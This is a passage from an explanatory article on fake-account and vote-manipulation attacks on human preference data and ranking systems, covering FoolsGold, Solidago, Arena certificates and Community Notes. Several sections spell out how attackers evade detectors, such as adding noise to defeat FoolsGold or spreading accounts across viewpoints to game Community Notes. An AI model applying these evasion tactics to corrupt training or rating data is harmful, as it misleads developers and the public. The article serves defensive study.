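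Berti-Equille and colleagues warn that shared taste can also make different people's answers match. Two people may rate every Star Wars film similarly because both love science fiction, and two others may agree on a series of political questions because they hold the same beliefs. Likewise, two honest raters who dislike long answers will both make the unpopular choice whenever most raters prefer the longer one.

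The platform could instead estimate what is normal within each group of like-minded raters. But if one person's accounts make up most of a group, their copied answers will look normal for that group.

### Fifty million pairs

A pool of 10,000 accounts contains just under 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999 / 2). Even a test that wrongly flags only one innocent pair in 10,000 will flag about 5,000 innocent pairs.

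Suppose one person in this pool holds 20 accounts, which form 190 pairs. Even if the test flags all 190, fewer than 4% of the pairs it flags will belong to the same person. If the false matches are spread randomly, they will involve about 6,300 accounts, so a platform that banned every account with a match would lose nearly two thirds of its raters.

The shared-mistakes test has this problem too. Two independent raters with 80% accuracy have about a one in 40,000 chance of sharing at least ten mistakes in 50 comparisons. Flagging every pair that shares at least ten would produce about 1,200 false alarms over all the pairs, and would still miss 44% of copied pairs because their owner made fewer than ten mistakes. With 100 comparisons and a threshold of 20 shared mistakes, the expected number of false alarms falls below one.

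But few accounts have that much work in common. Fewer than 1% of pairs of bookshops listed even ten of the same books. A labelling platform that sends each pair of responses to three random accounts will have even less overlap. Random assignment stops people from being paid for agreeing with themselves, but it also removes the data needed to catch them. The platform can give every account the same test questions, but an attacker who recognises them can answer them independently on each account and copy answers for the rest.

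Looking for groups instead of pairs helps. *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (@Scale, 2016) reports that LinkedIn groups accounts that share characteristics and classifies each whole cluster as benign or malicious, since a single fake account may look legitimate. If false matches are independent, a pool of 10,000 accounts will contain on average only 0.17 sets of three innocent accounts that all match one another. The person with 20 accounts forms 1,140 matching sets of three.

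If the software merges two groups of accounts whenever it finds one matching pair between them, a single false match can join honest people to an attacker. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, an older method of this kind put nearly everyone in one group because honest workers who had answered only a few questions happened to match both sides.

### Tests on crowd workers

Yuan and colleagues' method scores each pair of workers by how often their answers agree, then lowers the score if they have few questions in common. Two workers who agree on all three of their shared questions score 0.37, while two who agree on all ten score 0.86. The method repeatedly merges the most similar groups of workers until their similarity is close to what chance would produce. It then uses a few questions with known answers to decide which groups to reject.

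In simulations with two-option questions, the method found 83% of the fake accounts, and 84% of the accounts it flagged were fake. These figures depend on how common the fakes are. If 60% of the accounts were fake, as in a companion simulation, the method wrongly flagged about 24% of honest workers. With the same error rates but only 5% fakes, about 16% of the flagged accounts would be fake.

In the ChinaCrowds attack, 12 worker accounts had answered 300 questions, and one attacker controlled seven of the accounts. The first check covered ten accounts and flagged seven, of which six were the attacker's and one was an honest worker's. The method then correctly classified the remaining two accounts after six questions each.

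The method still worked fairly well when the simulated attackers gave different answers from different accounts 30% of the time. But Yuan and colleagues leave out attackers who study the detector and adapt to it. The thesis *Quality control and cost management in crowdsourcing* does consider them, and proposes disguising the test questions and reducing the influence of suspicious workers.

Lin and colleagues also reduce influence instead of deleting accounts. Their software combines each suspected group's reports into one value, so a group of five accounts no longer counts five times. In the Wi-Fi experiment, where ten of the 18 accounts were fake, this method was more accurate than a standard one in every setting they tested, whichever clue they used to form the groups. Volunteers who were wrongly grouped lost some influence but still contributed. With only ten volunteers, the experiment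 can't show how often such errors would occur in a large crowd.

### Down-weighting accounts that look alike

FoolsGold, a defence from 2020, applies this idea to federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each participant trains a copy of the model and sends back the changes, known as an update. FoolsGold adds up each participant's past updates and gives little weight to participants whose totals are too similar to someone else's.

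*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) tested FoolsGold on a model that predicts which hospital patients will die. The researchers divided 546,028 real admissions among ten simulated hospitals and added false participants starting in the tenth round of training. The scores below measure how well the model ranks patients by risk, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A similarity of 1 means that the false participants sent identical updates.

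| False participants | Similarity between their updates | Score with FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.889 |
| 15 of 25 | 1 | 0.888 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.99 | 0.893 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.92 | 0.893 |
| 5 of 15 | 0.5 | 0.464 |

FoolsGold withstood attacks in which identical participants made up 60% of the total, and it tolerated small differences between them. It also withstood ten false participants that trained on real records with the outcomes reversed, because their shared aim kept their updates similar. It failed when the attacker added enough random noise to halve the similarity. The false participants then resembled one another less than the honest hospitals did, because the hospitals were all learning from similar patients. FoolsGold therefore reduced the hospitals' weight, and by round 26 the five false participants had all the weight.

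The same reversal could happen with raters. Two honest raters who are each 80% accurate agree on 68% of pairs. Suppose an attacker's accounts vote together on five targeted pairs and answer 45 others at random. They agree only 55% of the time, so a filter that penalises similarity would penalise the honest raters more. A check on accuracy might catch the random answers, but the attacker could use a different AI model to give each account plausible answers.

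Tertulino and colleagues also tested an identity check that accepted updates only from hospitals with a credential. It rejected every false participant, whatever the update contained, and the score stayed at about 0.87. The check did not stop real hospitals from sending bad updates, and when the two largest did so, the average score fell to 0.41.

### Honest people who look alike

The calculation with sets of three accounts assumed that false matches are independent, but honest users who look alike come in groups. Five students in one house share an internet address, may own the same model of phone, and may start work at the same time after dinner. If the platform treats each clue as separate evidence, it will count the effect of living together several times.

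Raters from the same culture may agree on what is polite or funny, and share choices that look strange to everyone else. A developer that discounts them as duplicate accounts loses the minority opinions it may have hired them to provide. Training can also make different people rate alike. If a vendor teaches its workers to prefer answers with sources, they will all make the same mistake when the sources are false.

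*A Survey on Truth Discovery* describes a close parallel among websites, which may agree without copying one another because they use similar rules to extract their data.

The 2015 survey also describes co-copying, in which several sources copy their answers from a common source, as raters do when they use the same AI assistant.

Two strangers who both paste in the same assistant's choices on 50 comparisons will share about ten mistakes if the assistant is right 80% of the time, just as two accounts with one owner would. If each uses the assistant on a random half of the pairs and judges the rest personally with the same accuracy, they will share about four, compared with two for independent raters. Using different assistants may not reduce the overlap much, because the nine language models in Kohli's study had an average error correlation of 0.39. Two assistants with that correlation and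 80% accuracy would share about five mistakes.

Some paid raters use language models. Futurism reported that Scale AI's contributors have submitted machine-written reasoning, but its report doesn't establish how many raters let a model choose between responses. A platform would need that figure to estimate its false alarms.

Ten accounts may give matching answers because one person runs them all or because their separate owners use the same AI assistant. The developer gets only one judgement either way, so the cause matters little for the data, but it matters a great deal to the raters. A platform can reasonably count the answers as one judgement without accusing anyone of holding extra accounts. If it forbids AI assistance, it should investigate that as a separate offence.

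### What a flagged rater needs

A statistical match justifies investigating the accounts, but not banning them immediately. During the investigation, the platform can give the matching accounts less weight and withhold only the disputed pay. It should tell the rater what raised the suspicion, such as a shared device or unusually similar answers. Mugo, who said Outlier had blocked his 40 accounts, couldn't work out why. An honest rater with one account would find it just as hard to answer an unexplained accusation. The platform can describe the type of evidence without revealing the exact threshold, which attackers could use to avoid detection.

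The rater then needs a practical way to show that the accounts belong to different people. Two housemates could join the same video call, which one person with two accounts couldn't do without a helper. Strangers could each show an identity document or a personhood credential. Accounts rented from other people would still pass these checks. Since the platform would ask only flagged raters for proof, most people would keep their privacy.

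Someone who didn't make the original decision should review the appeal, with the power to restore the account, its weight and any withheld pay. The review should have a deadline, because a rater who lives on this income can't wait months. The platform should also record that the two accounts belong to different people, or it will flag the same housemates again.

Successful appeals give the platform a minimum count of its mistakes. If it flags 500 accounts, 100 appeal and 60 win, at least 60 were innocent. Some of the 400 who didn't appeal may also have been innocent but found work elsewhere. To estimate its error rate, the platform would have to investigate a random sample of all the accounts it flagged.

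## Can aggregation limit the harm from accounts nobody has identified?

Aggregation can limit this harm, but only by also limiting real people whom the site doesn't know. A site can cap the combined influence of all its unknown accounts, so that a thousand of them count for no more than ten. An honest newcomer without a trusted email address or an acquaintance on the site falls under the same cap. Other rules make the result harder to change, or require support from people who usually disagree, and these also limit some honest raters.

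The most complete working example is Solidago, the software behind the video-rating site Tournesol. Tournesol's comparisons have the same form as the ones developers collect about AI answers, and Solidago's designers planned for fake accounts.

### Rationing trust

Solidago gives every account a trust score between 0 and 1. An account starts at 1 if its owner has confirmed an email address at a domain where one person can't easily get several. For example, Hoang and colleagues say the World Health Organization's domain qualifies but Proton Mail's doesn't. Every other account starts at 0 and gains trust only if somebody vouches for it.

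Unlimited vouching would let one trusted person approve any number of their own extra accounts. The site could divide each person's trust among everyone they vouch for, but then every new vouch would take trust away from earlier recipients, and people would be reluctant to vouch. Solidago's compromise is a "sink", an imaginary recipient that counts as five people. If a user with trust T vouches for n accounts, each of them receives

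$$0.8 \times \frac{T}{n + 5}$$

The 0.8 is a decay factor that shrinks trust each time it passes from one account to another. A fully trusted user who vouches for one friend gives that friend 0.13. Vouching for a second friend reduces the first friend's share only to 0.11. If the user vouches for 95 accounts, each gets 0.008, for a total of 0.76. Recipients can pass trust on by the same formula, and no account's trust can exceed 1.

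The decay limits how much trust one person can create. A fully trusted user's vouches add at most 0.8 units directly, 0.64 when the recipients vouch for others, and so on, for a total of at most 4. Hoang and colleagues proved that removing one user's vouches changes the total trust on the site by at most four times that user's own trust.

Suppose Ana has a trusted address and opens extra accounts. She vouches for all of them, and they all vouch for one another. The formula gives ten such accounts about 1.1 units of trust in total, and a hundred about 3.2. With a hundred extra accounts, Ana has about 4.2 times an honest user's trust, whereas a site that simply counted accounts would give her 101 times an honest user's influence.

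All this depends on the list of trusted domains. Someone with addresses at a university and a hospital may start with two units, and an administrator who can create addresses at a trusted domain could start with hundreds.

### An allowance for strangers

If only trust counted, most visitors would have no say. Tournesol's users wanted untrusted people to count for something, so Solidago sets an allowance for each video:

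$$\text{allowance} = 2 + 0.1 \times (\text{total trust of the users who rated it})$$

It then gives every account that rated that video a minimum voting right, as high as the allowance permits, up to 1. If 30 fully trusted users have rated a video, the allowance is 5.

| Untrusted accounts that rate the video | Voting right of each | Combined voting right | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 9% |
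| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 5 | 14% |

An attacker gains nothing against the trusted users by opening more than five accounts, but can still dilute the votes of other untrusted users. Five honest newcomers would have a full vote each on this video. If an attacker adds 95 accounts, every untrusted account's voting right falls to 0.05. The newcomers' combined voting right drops from 5 to 0.25, and the attacker has the other 4.75.

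The fixed 2 in the formula matters most for videos that few trusted users have rated. If no trusted user has rated a video, unknown accounts alone decide its score. Even when some have, unknown accounts can outweigh them until the video has about 2.2 units of trust. Tournesol had collected more than 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos by September 2024, or about 11 comparisons per video, so many videos probably have few trusted raters.

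### Limiting how far a vote can move a score

An ordinary median does not protect an item that few people have rated. If only one person has rated a video, the median is that person's rating. Solidago therefore relies on *Lipschitz resilience*, the guarantee that one voter can move a score by at most L, and applies it to each unit of voting right.

Allouah and colleagues achieve this with a regularised median. If rater n gives a score x_n and has voting right w_n, the rule picks the value z that minimises

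$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n w_n\,|z - x_n|$$

The second part alone would give the ordinary median. It pulls the result towards each rater's score with a force equal to that rater's voting right, however far away the score is. The first part pulls the result back to zero like a spring, and a smaller L makes the spring stiffer.

With L = 0.1, the value Tournesol uses, one rater with a full vote who reports a score of 100 moves an unrated item from 0 to 0.1. If 20 raters all report 3, the result is 2, because at 2 the spring's pull toward 0 balances the raters' combined pull of 20. Ten hostile accounts with full votes could then lower the result to 1, but no further.

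The spring holds back a small group of honest raters as much as it does a small attack. In this example, the result reaches 3 only if at least 30 raters agree on a score of 3.

On a video that no trusted user has rated, the allowance gives all the unknown accounts together at most 2 units of voting right. Under the limit, they can therefore move the video's score by at most 0.2, which is about 20 points on the −100 to 100 scale that Tournesol displays.

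Tournesol also favours videos that nearly everyone likes over those that half the community loves and half hates. It does this by aiming for the 20th percentile, the score that about 80% of the voting weight exceeds, instead of the median. This makes a video easier to suppress than to promote. Suppose 30 fully trusted users have rated a video and fake accounts use the whole allowance of 5. Ignoring the spring, fake low scores move the result from the trusted users' 20th percentile to about their 7th, while fake high scores move it only to about their 23rd.

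### How well it works in tests

Allouah and colleagues tested their full method, which also puts raters on a common scale, with 150 simulated voters and 300 items. Honest voters had the same underlying preferences but used different scales, and each scored about 8% of the items. The malicious voters scored every item, all using the same set of random scores. Setting L to 0.1 made the method much more resistant to attack and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. Without a limit, the malicious voters could distort the common scale.

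When voters rated very few items, however, a simpler method did better. It stretched each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1 and took the median. The theory also shows that protection requires participation. The method is certain to recover preferences that everyone shares if the number of raters per item exceeds

$$\frac{8}{L} \left( \frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest gap between true scores}} \right)^2$$

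For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the guarantee requires 1,280 raters when L is 0.1 and 2,560 when L is 0.05. Halving each attacker's maximum influence therefore doubles the number of raters required, though fewer may be enough in practice.

Hoang and colleagues simulated all of Solidago with attackers whose preferences were the opposite of honest users'. A smaller L made the scores more resistant to these attackers but less accurate when most users were honest.

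The simulation favored the trust system because everyone with a trusted email address was honest and attackers vouched only for one another. Trust can reach an account only through a chain of vouches from a trusted address, so the attackers had none. The test therefore shows how the allowance and the spring perform, but not what happens when somebody like Ana has a trusted address. Tournesol has used the software since September 2023, and several active users said its scores had improved, but their reports don't show whether it resists attacks.

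### Favouring the status quo

A developer deciding only whether to replace one model with another can do without trust scores. In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) judge rules for such decisions by two properties. A rule is *safe* if fake accounts can't force a change that most real voters oppose, and *live* if real voters can still make a change that the fake accounts oppose.

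If everyone votes, adding virtual votes for the current model gives a rule both properties while the share of fake accounts, σ, is below a third. The virtual votes have the same effect as raising the share of votes that a change must exceed from a half to

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sigma}{2}$$

If 10% of accounts are fake, for example, a change needs more than 55% of the votes.

*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* extends the calculation to cases where a share μ of the accounts belongs to real people who stay away. If these people might all oppose the change, a rule can be both safe and live only when

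$$3\sigma + 2\mu < 1$$

Suppose 10 of 100 accounts are fake and 30 of the 90 real people don't vote, so 70 votes arrive. The developer must add 40 virtual votes for the current model, so a change needs 56 of the 70 actual votes. If all 10 fake accounts oppose it, 56 of the 60 real voters must support it.

If the people who don't vote have the same opinions as those who do, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1. In a large population, this means fake accounts must cast less than a third of the votes. In the example, ten virtual votes are now enough, and 41 of the 60 real voters can make the change. The paper proves that no other rule can be both safe and live beyond either limit.

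Public voting sites can rarely meet the stricter condition, because it fails whenever at least half of the accounts belong to people who don't vote, even if nobody cheats. The relaxed condition is easier to meet, but its underlying assumption is doubtful when one model's fans are more eager to vote than other people.

The same approach works for choosing a point on a scale. Suppose answers are currently 300 words long, 80 real raters want 600, and 20 accounts are fake. If the developer adds 20 virtual votes for 300 and takes the median, the result is 600 whatever the fake accounts report. The target rule, which is completely false-name-proof, would keep the length at 300 if even one account asked for that. A developer who assumes a limit on the share of fake accounts can therefore give real raters much more power.

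Shahaf and colleagues suggest estimating that share by sampling accounts at random, checking whether each is genuine, and adding a safety margin. If the check misses well-disguised accounts, the estimate will be too low. These rules also need a status quo. A model already in use provides one, but there is none when people compare two new answers to the same prompt or when a ranking has to place a newly released model.

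### Publishing how many false votes a claim withstands

A ranking site can keep its usual rules and tell readers how secure each result is against false votes. In *Certified Corruption Budgets*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) calculate a number to publish beside each claim that model A is better than model B. The claim holds unless more than that many of the votes between A and B were false.

The number comes from an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on A in every vote between the two models. If the gambler bets a fraction λ and the outcome W is 1 for a win by A, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie, each vote multiplies the money by

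$$1 + \lambda\,(W - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

With λ = 0.2, a win multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, a loss multiplies it by 0.9, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If A is never more likely to win than to lose, the gambler can't expect to make money, so the chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. Having more than $20 is therefore good evidence that A is better, with at most a 5% risk of error.

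Suppose A wins 600 votes and loses 400. The gambler then has 1.1⁶⁰⁰ × 0.9⁴⁰⁰, or about $3.4 million. Each forged win multiplies the money by 1.1, so the site can allow for each suspected forgery by dividing by 1.1. It can do this 126 times before the money falls below $20, so the claim withstands 126 forged votes.

Altering a vote does more damage than forging one, because an attacker who turns a loss into a win both removes a loss and adds a win. A factor of 0.9 becomes 1.1, which multiplies the money by 1.22, or about 1.1 × 1.1. The site can divide by 1.22 only 60 times, so the same claim withstands 60 altered votes.

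Someone who uses extra accounts to vote more than once on a public site is forging votes. A paid rater who compares two answers and deliberately picks the wrong one is altering a vote, because the developer would otherwise have received an honest judgement. A developer who buys comparisons should therefore use the lower number.

The best bet size depends on how far apart the models are, so Khosravi and Huo run 14 bets of different sizes and average them. They applied the method to 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024.

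| Claim | Votes between the two models | Wins minus losses | Forged votes it withstands | Altered votes it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B over Llama 3 8B | 14,858 | 2,287 | 2,056 | 1,009 |
| Claude 3 Opus over Llama 3 70B | 11,971 | 1,304 | 1,053 | 517 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet over Claude 3 Haiku | 6,751 | 400 | 214 | 104 |
| Claude 3 Opus over GPT-4 (January 2024) | 7,190 | 222 | 11 | 5 |
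| GPT-4 Turbo over Claude 3 Opus | 6,470 | 69 | Not certified | Not certified |

These figures support only the claim that the first model has had an advantage at some point. A separate calculation for the claim that the model leads on average gives slightly lower figures, such as 1,940 forged votes for the two Llama models.

The figures fall further if the site makes many claims at once, because each claim is another chance to be wrong. The claim that GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstands 53 forged votes if it is the only claim made, but the method can't certify it when the site makes claims about every pair. Certificates are therefore least useful at the top of a ranking, where a few false votes can change the leader.

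An ordinary confidence interval protects much less against an attacker who times the attack well. In replays of three close pairs, Khosravi and Huo added forged votes for the slightly worse model in one burst. A standard interval, recalculated as votes arrived, favored the wrong model 40% of the time after 100 forged votes and almost always after 400. The new method did so about 1% of the time. When the attacker altered 100 votes instead, the certificate for forged votes always failed, while the one for altered votes was wrong about 1% of the time.

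Khosravi and Huo caution that the certificates are measured in votes rather than attackers. At 20 votes per account, one person would need 103 accounts to cast the 2,057 votes that would exceed the first figure in the table. Verifying those accounts by phone would cost about $27 at the American price of 26 cents each. Getting the right pairings would be much harder. If the site drew pairs from 129 models uniformly at random, the two Llama models would be paired once in 8,256 draws on average, and the attacker would need about 17 million interactions. A site that let visitors choose which models to compare would remove this obstacle.

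The certificate also doesn't change the ranking, and an attacker can remove a correct certificate. In another replay, 1,986 false losses for Llama 3 70B were enough to remove its certificate over the smaller model.

### Requiring agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, doesn't accept a large number of supporters as sufficient. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. To appear publicly, a note needs support from people who usually disagree. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe how the software predicts user u's rating of note n:

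$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is the user's general leniency, and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The numbers f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political leaning. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings and publishes a note only if i_n exceeds about 0.40.

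If a thousand users with similar views praise a note, the match between f_u and f_n can account for their praise, so i_n stays low. It rises when users from both ends of the scale praise the note, because a match in viewpoint can't account for both groups. Someone with fifty accounts that always vote alike therefore gains little.

But an attacker can make the accounts appear to disagree. Each account first rates other notes to place itself at a chosen point on the scale, and then all the accounts praise the target note. X publishes the ratings and the code after a delay, so the attacker can train a model to predict where each note lies on the scale. In a simulation, Selvam and colleagues spread 100 accounts across most of the scale by having each one rate 100 notes.

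They then calculated how many extra ratings would lift recent notes over the threshold. When accounts could take only positions that the simulated accounts had reached, fewer than ten extra ratings were enough for 7.0% of notes with below-median helpfulness scores. When accounts could take any position found among real users, the figure was 10.7%. They estimated the cost at about $30, mostly for ten prepaid phone plans at $3 a month.

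An unhelpful rating can sometimes raise a note's score. To place a note, the software in effect draws a line through the ratings, with viewpoint along the horizontal axis, and i_n is the line's height at the centre. Suppose the existing raters are all moderately left of centre and like the note. An unhelpful rating from an account on the far left pulls down that end of the line, which makes the line steeper and raises its height at the centre.

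These results concern only the core formula. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and they describe other safeguards, including a search for accounts that often rate the same notes and a recalculation without the most active 0.1% of raters. The research also led X to add a check based on ratings it had requested from users. If a note's score among those users differs too much from its overall score, X doesn't show it as helpful. If X asked a random 1% of users about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the estimated cost to roughly $3,000. Everyone can still rate any note, so the check adds little burden for honest users.

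There are also signs of coordinated rating on the real site. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2023 Wired report in which insiders said that organised groups had infiltrated Community Notes. Such groups could do this with one account per person, so the report isn't evidence that one person ran many accounts. The problem for the software would be much the same, though.

Suppressing a note can be easier than promoting one. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the published code on 1.8 million simulated ratings. When about 20% of raters marked down helpful notes from one side, almost none of those notes appeared, while notes from the other side were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or rated mainly their own side's notes, as few as 5% of raters could be enough.

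The software discards raters who often disagree with its final decisions. In tests where attackers targeted helpful notes of every kind, this filter stopped working once they made up about 12% of raters, because the attackers had shifted the decisions it judged raters against. A block of accounts can look reliable for the same reason when a developer judges raters by agreement.

Requiring agreement can keep helpful notes from appearing even without an attack. In most of Truong and colleagues' simulations with only honest raters, more than 40% of helpful notes never appeared. In a smaller test where every rater judged every note, only 1.3% of helpful notes failed to appear. Much of the loss may therefore occur because notes have too few ratings to show agreement, and most AI answers receive far fewer ratings than a typical note.

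### Real people who look like extra accounts

Suppose 300 real people from a small language community rate a video on Tournesol, and none of them has a trusted address or a voucher. Thirty trusted users from elsewhere rate it too. The 300 people make up 91% of the raters but have only 14% of the voting rights, the same share one person would get from 300 extra accounts.

If one fully trusted member of the community joins and vouches for all of them, and they all vouch for one another, the group's share rises to about 25%. It can't rise much further, because one trusted person's vouches can create at most four units of trust, whether the recipients are 300 real people or 300 of Ana's accounts.

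The operator could raise the allowance for strangers. At present, their maximum share of the voting rights falls towards 9% as the number of trusted raters grows. If the allowance grew by 1 unit for each unit of trust, instead of 0.1, the community could get about half of the voting rights, but so could Ana. Adding the community's university or professional association to the list of trusted domains would help the community's members without helping Ana, unless she has an address there. However, the operator would then decide which institutions count, and people who belong to none of them would still depend on vouches.

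Raters who need privacy also lose influence. Tournesol lets users hide a rating, for example if they fear retaliation for endorsing criticism of their government. Solidago gives hidden ratings half the usual weight because outsiders can't audit them.

Requiring agreement across viewpoints disadvantages minorities in a different way. Suppose blind users value answers that describe every image in detail, and most other users find the descriptions tedious. A rule like that of Community Notes would attribute the blind users' support to a shared viewpoint and give those answers a low score, as it would if one person had invented the group using fake accounts. MaxMin training would protect the blind users, but also the invented group.

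The rule may not even detect that the blind users are a group. Community Notes places everyone on a single scale, and people who share a disability may be spread all along it. The software would then treat their support as scattered praise for an answer most raters dislike. A developer could add more dimensions, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the software might then treat differences in writing style or humour as differences in viewpoint, and an attacker could imitate those too.
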